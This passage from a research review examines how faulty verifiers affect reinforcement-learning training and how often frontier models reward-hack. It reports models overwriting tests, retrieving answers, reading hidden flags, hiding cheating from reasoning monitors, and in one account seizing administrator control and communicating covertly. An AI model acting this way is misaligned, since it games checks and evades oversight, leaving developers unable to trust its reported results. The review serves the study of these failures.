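| Zhong and colleagues | Larger projects | No | No honest solution passes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Larger programs | No | No |

Thaman's hard versions and the work of Helff and colleagues both separate task difficulty from the opportunity to exploit fairly well. Their results agree with those from Wordle, which makes it more likely that at least some models use exploits more often when honest success becomes less likely. Because these experiments keep the opportunities fixed or nearly fixed, they can't show whether real verifiers offer more of them on harder tasks. SpecBench lets the opportunities vary, but its larger tasks also require more work.

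## Training experiments with faulty verifiers

An audit can count the wrong responses a verifier accepts, but finding out what a model learns from them requires a training run. Zhang trained two copies of a model, changing only the tests that decided the reward.

Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small coding model, for 400 steps with GRPO on the same 250 MBPP tasks. One copy's rewards came from the original tests and the other's from the much larger extended suite. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds and committed to the main analyses before seeing any results. Zhang then used extended tests to score both copies on 292 held-out tasks.

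The copy trained on the original tests received 8.4 points more reward during training but scored 0.2 points lower on the held-out tasks. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this deficit was 0.75 points, half the largest loss that Zhang had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

The bound is less reassuring because neither copy learned much. They gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on the HumanEval tasks, or about 2 points overall. A deficit of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The experiment therefore rules out serious damage, but the weak tests could still have substantially reduced the benefit of training.

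### Why the accepted errors did not grow

About 15% of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the extended ones. This share barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Zhang inspected all 2,821 of these programs and found real bugs in 47.6%. Most of the others failed because the extended tests were faulty or invalid, or because the programs followed a different convention. Since the errors cluster on a few tasks, the underlying share of real bugs could be anywhere from 36% to 61%. In two other model families, the shares were 45% and 63%.

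Zhang then trained both families for 800 steps, and the errors still didn't grow. The evidence is fairly strong for one family, but the other's runs varied so much that Zhang would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

The lack of growth is a little surprising, because the weak tests did push the model toward wrong programs. In 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extended tests, so wrong programs received all of the positive advantage. However, these groups came largely from tasks where wrong programs of this kind already dominated. In groups with mixed rewards, about 95% of the accepted programs on the leakiest tasks were false positives, which left their share little room to rise, compared with only 2% on tasks that had looked sound before training. The softmax example in the theory section predicts that whichever accepted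 type starts out more common will pull ahead, and on many MBPP tasks one type may already have dominated before training began.

### Predicting the weak spots

Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and measured the share of accepted solutions that failed the extended tests. This "leakiness" score predicted which tasks would later reward false positives, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80, or 0.79 after controlling for task difficulty. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match perfectly. In a regression with both measures, the coefficient was 0.896 for leakiness and −0.049 for difficulty.

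Difficulty therefore can't fully explain bad rewards. Two equally hard tasks can reward very different numbers of wrong programs, depending on their tests. But hard tasks may tend to have leakier tests. Suppose difficulty has a correlation of 0.3 with leakiness and affects rewards only through it. Controlling for difficulty would then lower the correlation between leakiness and bad rewards from 0.80 to about 0.79, which is what Zhang found.

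The leakiness score is also least informative on the hardest tasks, because it depends on accepted solutions and those tasks have few. Of the 250 training tasks, 21 could not be scored. In each of the three model families, one task with a leakiness of zero later gave more than half of its rewards to false positives. The untrained models had passed those tasks only one to four times in 16 attempts, so the zero scores were very weak evidence that the verifier was reliable.

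This check requires few resources and is quite useful for the tasks it can score. The false positives were so concentrated that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of them.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* reports much worse outcomes. The researchers trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly, and deliberately added errors to the verifier. Some errors were random, while others depended on the response. For example, one verifier accepted every response containing the word "python". The table shows the models' accuracy on new sums after 500 steps.

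| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

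Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the Youden index analysis predicts, though OLMo3-7B had not caught up by the end of training. With the non-random false positives, accuracy stalled well below its usual level or collapsed. It could collapse even when the initial false positive rate was very low.

The two trigger words had such different effects because models gave different kinds of answers when using them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" started with the word and then mostly solved the sum correctly. Soon nearly every response passed, so the rewards in each group were equal and learning stopped. Models rewarded for "python" wrote a program they couldn't run and made up its output, and training reinforced this habit until they could hardly add.

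To test this explanation, the researchers ran 51 more training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They first measured how often the untrained model used each phrase and whether the phrase tended to appear in good responses. For the second measure, which they call the conditional advantage, they averaged the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given to all the responses containing the phrase. It is negative when responses with the phrase are worse than average. The table gives four examples.

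| Trigger phrase | Use before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase that appeared with wrong answers ruined the model, which ended up repeating its prompt. A rarer such phrase disappeared before it did much harm. Phrases that appeared with correct answers spread whether they were common or rare, and led to a plateau.

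Models recovered more easily from false negatives. When the verifier rejected every response in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that depended on that word had no effect on it.

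### Unreliable triggers and occasional trusted checks

The "python" trigger became almost harmless when it worked only half the time. A triggered response then earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer earned 1. Early in training, both earned more than the average response. Once the model solved more than half of the sums, triggered responses earned less than average, and training presumably began to suppress them. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, it delayed learning much longer, and one run began to collapse before it recovered.

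This suggests how difficulty could matter, although the experiment used only one level. The researchers chose sums on which accuracy would rise from about 20% to 90%. If a model could never solve more than 30% of its problems, using a trigger that worked half the time would yield above-average reward throughout training. A verifier flaw that is harmless on moderately hard problems could therefore ruin training on very hard ones.

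The researchers also tried replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some of the training steps. Doing this on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but it didn't prevent collapse. It required about 12,800 verdicts from the perfect verifier in a run of 128,000 responses. Using the perfect verifier on half the steps, which required 64,000 verdicts, prevented collapse.

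Even then, models usually kept using the trigger. They learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the faulty verifier accepted every answer and they learned only from the trusted steps. Occasional trusted checks can therefore protect a model's accuracy without removing the habit it learned from the faulty verifier.

### When correct answers are scarce

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, directly varied the supply of correct answers. They trained Phi-4-mini (about four billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B (about three billion) on LeetCode programming problems. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, although they were not prompted to. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test.

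On medium and hard problems, training went through the same three phases in all five seeds for both models. For about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but included real checks that their own programs failed. They then mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, replacing them with print statements that could not fail, and this exploit became dominant.

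By the end of training, Phi-4-mini used an exploit on 99.9% of new LeetCode problems when it had access to the tests, and Llama-3.2-3B did so on 78.9%. Without access, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without the loophole. Llama-3.2-3B solved 1.9%, compared with 6.8% for its copy.

Wu and Tang then replaced the hard problems with easy ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems and never returned to the exploit, but Llama-3.2-3B returned to it. Llama-3.2-3B also solved fewer of the easy problems, so solve rate seems to explain the result better than the problems' official difficulty does.

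Easy and hard problems differ in other ways too, so Wu and Tang also limited how many correct responses could influence each update. Each step produced 256 responses, and as they lowered the limit from 50 correct responses to 10, both models returned to the exploit sooner. This is the best evidence in these studies that scarce rewards for correct responses make exploits more likely, because lowering the limit reduces those rewards without making the loophole easier to find.

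The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. Wu and Tang sampled 16 programs per problem. Suppose that all 16 compile, one uses a working exploit and none of the others is correct. The exploit gets an advantage of 3.87. If eight of the others are correct, nine programs pass and the exploit gets only 0.88, the same as each correct program. An exploit on a hard problem can therefore get an advantage more than four times as large, and no other program in its group gets a positive one.

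Wu and Tang's remedy lowers a response's reward when the model's internal activations resemble those it produces for sentences about taking shortcuts. It reduced Phi-4-mini's exploit rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised its solve rate without access to the tests from 1.2% to 12.0%. The loophole was artificial, and Wu and Tang note that blocking access to the tests would generally be simpler.

### Exploits inherited from earlier training

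A model can also pick up exploits before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately, so they knew when a passing response was an exploit.

The researchers first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to exploit the test. They then fine-tuned the other models on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. This is a common way to prepare a small model. They kept 15,599 solutions that had passed the test, and about 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, were exploits.

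After this preparation, the exploit rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during reinforcement learning. The smaller Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. The examples also affected which exploit a model used. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, whereas a model that had discovered exploits on its own changed the target number to one it could reach.

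Exploits in the training data are related to problem difficulty, because o4-mini occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. If a teacher model solves 95% of its problems and cheats on a fifth of the rest, about 1% of its passing solutions are exploits. If it solves only half of a harder set and cheats at the same rate on the rest, about 17% are exploits. Keeping only the solutions that pass the test doesn't remove the exploits, since they pass it too.

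Models started hacking sooner when a larger share of their training data was exploits. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. The models with 5% were the slowest to start hacking, although one of them eventually reached a rate of about 80%. When the researchers removed every exploit from the original data, Qwen2.5-7B hardly hacked during reinforcement learning and correctly solved about 78% of the problems, the best result of any remedy they tried.

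Exploits don't always appear this easily. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI tried to produce them with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of verifier flaw. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for flaws. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent exploits in that gap were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the tests had missed.

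Qwen3-8B reached an exploit rate of 75% in Wu and Tang's setup, so Qwen3 models can learn to exploit faulty verifiers. The kind of loophole probably explains much of the difference from EleutherAI's results. In Wu and Tang's experiment, one simple edit worked on every problem, whereas EleutherAI's models had to work out different flaws from hints in the problem descriptions.

How often a model exploits flaws also depends on the model. EleutherAI fine-tuned four models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for flaws, two of the four, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, exploited about 35% of the cases. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% and Qwen3 32B fewer than 5%.

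### Whether better tests produce better models

If weak tests harm training, replacing them should produce a better model. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 contest problems, using either TACO's tests or their own HardTests, and evaluated the resulting models on 105 other problems. The last column shows how many of these problems each model solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Model | Single-attempt accuracy | Solved within ten attempts |
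|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Training with TACO's tests slightly lowered single-attempt accuracy. Training with HardTests did better on both measures, but the larger gap, in the last column, is only eight problems. Each training job was also short, and He and colleagues chose the best version from its first 100 steps.

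They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned the same model on its own solutions. Training on solutions that passed HardTests gave a single-attempt accuracy of 36.0%, compared with 32.8% for training on randomly chosen solutions. Both figures are below the model's original 38.5%, so in this case better filtering reduced the loss in accuracy but didn't prevent it.

Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B. Adding their targeted tests to CodeContests+ improved the model's results within five attempts at every difficulty level. The single-attempt gains were largest on medium problems, as were the gains Wang and colleagues got from better tests.

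These gains are larger than Zhang's 0.2 points, probably because the original contest tests were worse. On the hardest contest problems, most of the small model's programs that passed TACO's tests were wrong, a far larger share than in Zhang's experiment, so better tests had more errors to correct than they did on MBPP. Contest problems are also harder than MBPP exercises, and none of these comparisons separates the difficulty of the training problems from the quality of their tests.

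### Reconciling the results

Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of the conflicting results in their survey by separating verifier errors that a model can learn to trigger from those it can't. The table uses their classification.

| Kind of error | Examples | Usual effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Reversed verdicts | Slower learning, sometimes lower final accuracy |
| Systematic, and the model can learn to trigger it | The word "python", overwritten tests | Plateau or collapse |
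| Systematic, but tied to particular problems | Weak MBPP tests, wrong answer keys | Little change or a gradual loss |

Zhang found almost no harm, while rewarding the word "python" destroyed a model's arithmetic, because the two exploits differed in how well they carried over between problems. An incorrect program that passes the few tests of one MBPP task usually earns nothing on the next. The word "python" earned a reward on every problem, so each success made the model more likely to use it everywhere. The train puzzles in Helff and colleagues' paired runs also had a loophole that worked across problems.

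Errors tied to particular problems can still lower accuracy substantially if there are enough of them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Replacing answers this way resembles using majority-vote answers on problems that are too hard for the model.

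The classification does not fully predict the outcome of training, which also depends heavily on the model. In another study from the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the Youden index was still positive. Even when a model can trigger a flaw, the result can vary between runs. When researchers trained a model against a language-model judge, the model collapsed in five of ten runs on MATH, mostly by giving empty responses that the judge accepted.

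Benchmark accuracy can rise even when the rewards are uninformative. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, close to the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that many of the test problems were in the Qwen model's training data. On AIME 2025, a newer set of problems, the gains mostly disappeared.

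This is a serious concern because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use a Qwen model. The models rarely have more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks are mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained models as agents on long tasks and measured the effect of verifier errors. Results from small models on short problems may not carry over to much larger models, which can find exploits that small ones never produce but can also solve more problems honestly.

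There is even less evidence on difficulty. Of the experiments described here, only Wu and Tang's varied the difficulty of the training problems, and they compared just two sets. Zhang adjusted for difficulty statistically, and the trigger-word experiments used sums of one difficulty. A more direct test would train the same model on easy and hard problems, using verifiers that make the same kinds of errors at the same rates, and measure what it learned with a trusted check.

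## What has been observed in frontier models

In most of the training experiments, researchers planted the flaws themselves and used models with a few billion parameters. Frontier developers train much larger models on much harder tasks but publish little about that training. The public evidence comes mainly from tests of finished models, with a few accounts of what developers saw during training.

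### Two reports from 2025

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker described exploits by reasoning models during training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes some of the models' written reasoning. In one case, the model kept running out of time. It noticed that the tests only called the main function and checked its return value, so it decided to report success whenever the input was empty. In another, the model concluded that its "only option" was to read a variable inside the test.

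In both cases the model seemed to have failed to solve the problem honestly, and it knew something about how the test worked. The quotations can't show which mattered more. They are also selected examples, and they don't include exploit rates for easy and hard problems.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. Rogero reproduces its comparison of four prompts. The model used exploits in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use methods that the task's designer probably intended. These rates are all multiples of 5%, so each may come from as few as 20 runs, which is too few to rank the prompts. But the model clearly used exploits often with all four prompts.

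Later results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that exploit rates depend heavily on the tasks. According to Rogero, METR found that the model attempted exploits in about 80% of its runs on an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, often by trying to obtain the grading material. On two software repair benchmarks, access to published fixes raised its score by less than one point. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the first is a rate of attempts and the second is a gain in score, but a difference this large within one model probably has more to do with the tasks and what the model could access than with a general tendency to cheat.

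Either harder tasks or easier access to the scoring could explain such differences. In the experiments described earlier, Thaman found that each has an effect. According to Rogero, METR found in 2026 that models that behave well on standard tasks may use exploits again on harder variants.

### How cheating changes a measured ability

METR rates models by their time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to do it. The time horizon is hard to estimate when a model cheats in some runs. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly four times, fails honestly once and passes by cheating five times. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 80% if the evaluator drops them and 90% if they count as successes.

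METR (2026) found this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task doesn't allow. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

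| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates reliable. Counting the runs as failures may be too strict, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Dropping the runs assumes the model would have done as well on those tasks as in its other runs.

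After METR dropped the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limits, so the model must have cheated in every usable run on those tasks. This is good evidence that cheating can occur in most runs on the hardest tasks in a test set. METR's summary gives no rates for shorter tasks, however, so we can't tell from it how steeply cheating rose with task length. A training run that failed to detect the cheating would have used the third row's scoring and rewarded all of it.

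Ordinary statistical choices matter more as models approach the top of METR's test set. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modeling mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were describing abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

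METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly where a program could check the result, but did worse on tasks that require judgment. For example, when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. Training on automatic rewards would probably produce this gap even if the rewards were perfectly accurate, so the gap isn't itself evidence of exploits.

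### Cheating on problems a model could solve

Data from Cursor, a coding software company, suggest that models cheat fairly often even on problems they can solve. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) examined Claude Opus 4.8's runs on the repository benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Because developers had already fixed the bugs, the model could sometimes find the answer on the web or in the project's history. Another model read 731 of the runs and judged that Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful ones.

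Jain then removed the project history and blocked nearly all internet access, and the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the first score comes from the 731 runs, about 640 passed, and about 400 of those used a retrieved fix. Blocking retrieval reduced the number of passes by only about 100, so the model could have solved roughly three-quarters of those 400 tasks without looking up the answer.

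Retrieving a fix differs from fooling a weak test because the retrieved code is usually correct. The tests correctly accept it, but the model is rewarded for finding an answer instead of working one out. Retrieval can also work on thousands of problems, and the training experiments found that models most readily learn shortcuts that work on many problems.

Jain ran a similar comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages. The last column gives a rough estimate of how often retrieval let a model solve tasks it couldn't otherwise solve. It divides the points gained from open access by the share of tasks the model failed under the strict conditions. All models except Composer 2.5 are at the highest effort setting in Jain's results.

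| Model | Open access | Strict conditions | Share of strict failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 13% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 27% |

With open access, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6. Under strict conditions it scored 6.0 points higher, so access to existing fixes accounts for more than half of the apparent improvement. The two GPT models show no such increase. These figures are net effects from separate runs, and blocking the internet could also have removed legitimate help. Jain notes that the gaps depend on the prompt and that models tried to cheat more often when instructed to keep working without stopping.

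The Claude results are evidence that a model can become better at solving tasks honestly while becoming more likely to use an exploit on the tasks it still can't solve that way. They don't show that difficulty caused the exploits, because Opus 4.8 retrieved answers to many tasks it could already solve.

### Tasks with a hidden flag

Cybersecurity tests are a more extreme example of the difference between a correct answer and an honest solution. The model has to break into a simulated system and find a "flag", a hidden string of characters. A grader can easily check whether the flag is correct, but can't tell from the flag how the model got it.

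In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 such tasks for the security company Dreadnode and audited every run. With the basic prompt, models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. This means 37.1% of passes involved cheating, even though nothing was wrong with the flag check. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag from the software running the test. Only about a fifth of the worst-affected model's passes were honest.

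The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating would mean failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, some models switched from searching the web to probing the test's software. Four models cheated more under this prompt, but that may be chance, because the 1,518 runs included only one for each combination of 22 models, 23 tasks and three prompts.

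The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also studied cheating in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined attempted to cheat and that more capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less often. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of models as five. Five models can show that cheating is common, but they are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between capability and how often models cheat.

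One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a setup error. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. AISI's security held, and no information leaked. This is only one case, but it suggests that failure can make exploits more serious as well as more frequent. Rogero reaches a similar conclusion from other incidents, such as agents in Alibaba's Qwen project that looked for other commands when developers blocked certain actions on GitHub.

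### Lower rates in the newest models

On December 6, 2026, TechRadar reported in a headline that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks (Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). The article appears to be based on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, had launched a few days earlier. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios.

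Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes scenarios that cover 11 environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. For example, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

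| Model | Average cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was less than a third of its predecessor Opus 5's on the same scenarios. Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the ranking mean little, but sampling error can't explain the gap between 4% and 50%. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from a 20% rate on one scenario and 0% on the rest.

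The drops described earlier, on selected SWE-bench Pro tasks and on Anthropic's impossible coding tasks, also suggest that the newer models really cheat less.

However, Gray Swan's data don't fully support the headline about complex tasks. Gray Swan describes its scenarios as "ordinary tasks", and an average over 25 of them doesn't show whether models cheat more when honest success is unlikely. Many of the violations also have little to do with fooling a verifier. An agent that deletes another team's file has done something wrong, but an automatic check would correctly find more free disk space.

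*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small test of Claude models in an environment built to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line that told the model the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 can also recognize a test without being told, it may cheat less on a cheating benchmark than in ordinary work.

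On a broader benchmark that peralice was still developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two tied on Gray Swan's tasks. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed programming task after peralice raised the target score to make an honest solution harder. Peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. Still, the results show how much cheating rates and the models' ranking can change with the tasks.

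MIRI's review, published in September, found mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cheating rose with capability in Cursor's data, except among GPT models, and on ImpossibleBench, except among Claude models, but it fell on SpecBench. The review predates the lowest-scoring models on Gray Swan's list, so it doesn't contradict the recent fall in cheating rates. However, its evidence makes it unlikely that greater capability caused that fall. A more plausible explanation, from AISI, is that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including training meant to make it behave well.

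A model that exploits its grader less often may still be seeking reward. In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Rogero explains that they fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 on assumptions about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward, then examined what it did when the two conflicted. The model strongly favored what the grader would reward, increasingly so as training progressed. This measures motivation, not how often exploits occur. A model that seeks reward has no reason to cheat when it expects an honest solution to score just as well, or expects to be caught, so it could cheat very rarely on ordinary tasks and much more often on hard tasks with weak checks. o3 dates from 2025, so the result may not apply to models trained since.

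### What published rates miss

Published exploit rates include only detected exploits. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, monitors missed many more exploits on repository tasks than on contest problems. If a model used exploits in 10% of its runs on each type of task, monitors with those detection rates would report about 9% for contest problems and 4% to 6.5% for repository tasks, making the harder repository tasks look safer than the contest problems when the true rates were the same.

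AISI calls its own rates lower bounds for this reason. It used a language model to search for cheating and tested that model against cases people had found by hand. Asking the models about their cheating was not a reliable way to find it, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes, whereas one earlier audit of cybersecurity runs had found it in 3.4% of successful runs and another in 0.3% of all logs. The models, tasks and denominators differ, but with rates that vary a hundredfold, the usual rate is unclear.

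Developers can also miss exploits in their own training. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months, at first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of it only when the system crashed in July 2026. OpenAI fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test. Any exploit rate OpenAI calculated before the crash would have missed this activity.

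Training can also make exploits harder to see. Baker and colleagues found that when developers penalize a model for what a monitor finds in its reasoning, the model may keep cheating but stop writing about it. METR therefore considered GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, and said that seeing much less misbehavior in future models could increase its concern. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. It may have noticed tests less often or written about them less. The newest models' low rates are ambiguous in the same way, although cheating is harder to hide from an independent test that examines an agent's actions than from one that relies on its reasoning.

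Companies also influence what the public learns. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could help other developers. That study wasn't about exploits, but similar limits could apply to any account of a company's training.

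Companies choose what to report, and they sometimes report results that make them look worse. Jain reported that Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, gained 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro from open access, more than any other model in the study. OpenAI gave METR information about internal incidents that it could have withheld. A company that looks carefully and publishes what it finds may appear to have a worse problem than one that does neither, so the number of disclosures is a poor basis for comparing companies.

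Exploit rates are also hard to compare over time because evaluators replace tasks as models master them. Rates on an old set may fall only because exploits have moved to harder problems, as Gabor and colleagues warned. Switching to a new set changes the difficulty, the available exploits and the quality of the checks at once. Some unsolved tasks also have faulty tests, as in SWE-bench Verified. To measure the effect of difficulty, an evaluator would have to remove the faulty tasks, then publish each model's honest solve rate and exploit rate on the same remaining tasks. Jain's comparison of open and strict conditions comes closest, but it covers only one kind of exploit and reports averages for whole benchmarks.

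## What can be known when nobody can check the accepted answers

To count a verifier's mistakes, researchers must compare it with a better check, such as official contest tests, a held-out test suite or an expert reader. When a problem is too hard for anyone to judge, no better check exists, and a developer has only the record of the training run. Moya and colleagues prove that nobody can determine from this record whether the accepted responses are right.

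They hold the verifier fixed, assume that it accepts every correct response, and let training follow the exact gradient of expected reward. The theory section gave their condition for the wrong share of accepted responses to grow, but a growing wrong share doesn't always make the model worse. If *p* is the probability of acceptance and *q* the wrong share, the model's accuracy is *p*(1−*q*), which changes at the rate

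$$(1-q)\frac{dp}{dt} - p\frac{dq}{dt}$$

The first term is the accuracy gained from accepting more responses, and the second is the accuracy lost when a larger share of accepted responses are wrong. Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 40% to 60%, and 30% of accepted responses are wrong at the start. If that share rises to 50%, accuracy goes from 28% to 30%. If it rises to 60%, accuracy falls to 24%, though the developer sees the same increase in reward in both cases.

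### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

The proof compares two cases. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Everything else is the same, including the starting model, the verifier and the random choices made during training.

Both runs begin with the same model, so they draw the same problem and response. The verifier returns the same reward because it is a fixed program with no access to the truth. The algorithm then makes the same update, so the next step also begins with the same model. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two records match throughout, including the responses, rewards, parameters, gradients and anything computed from them. If the random choices are not fixed, the two records have the same probability distribution.

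A monitor that reads only this record must therefore behave the same way in both cases. If it raises an alarm in 90% of runs that contain accepted errors, it also raises a false alarm in 90% of the matching runs that contain none.

Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't help identify them. Moya and colleagues show that, for any accepted response, there is a possible truth consistent with the record under which the monitor mislabels that response at least half the time. They also show that no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong responses without also reducing correct ones, because the correct and wrong responses could be swapped without changing the record. This result applies to the common penalty for drifting from the original model, because that penalty uses only the model and the verifier.

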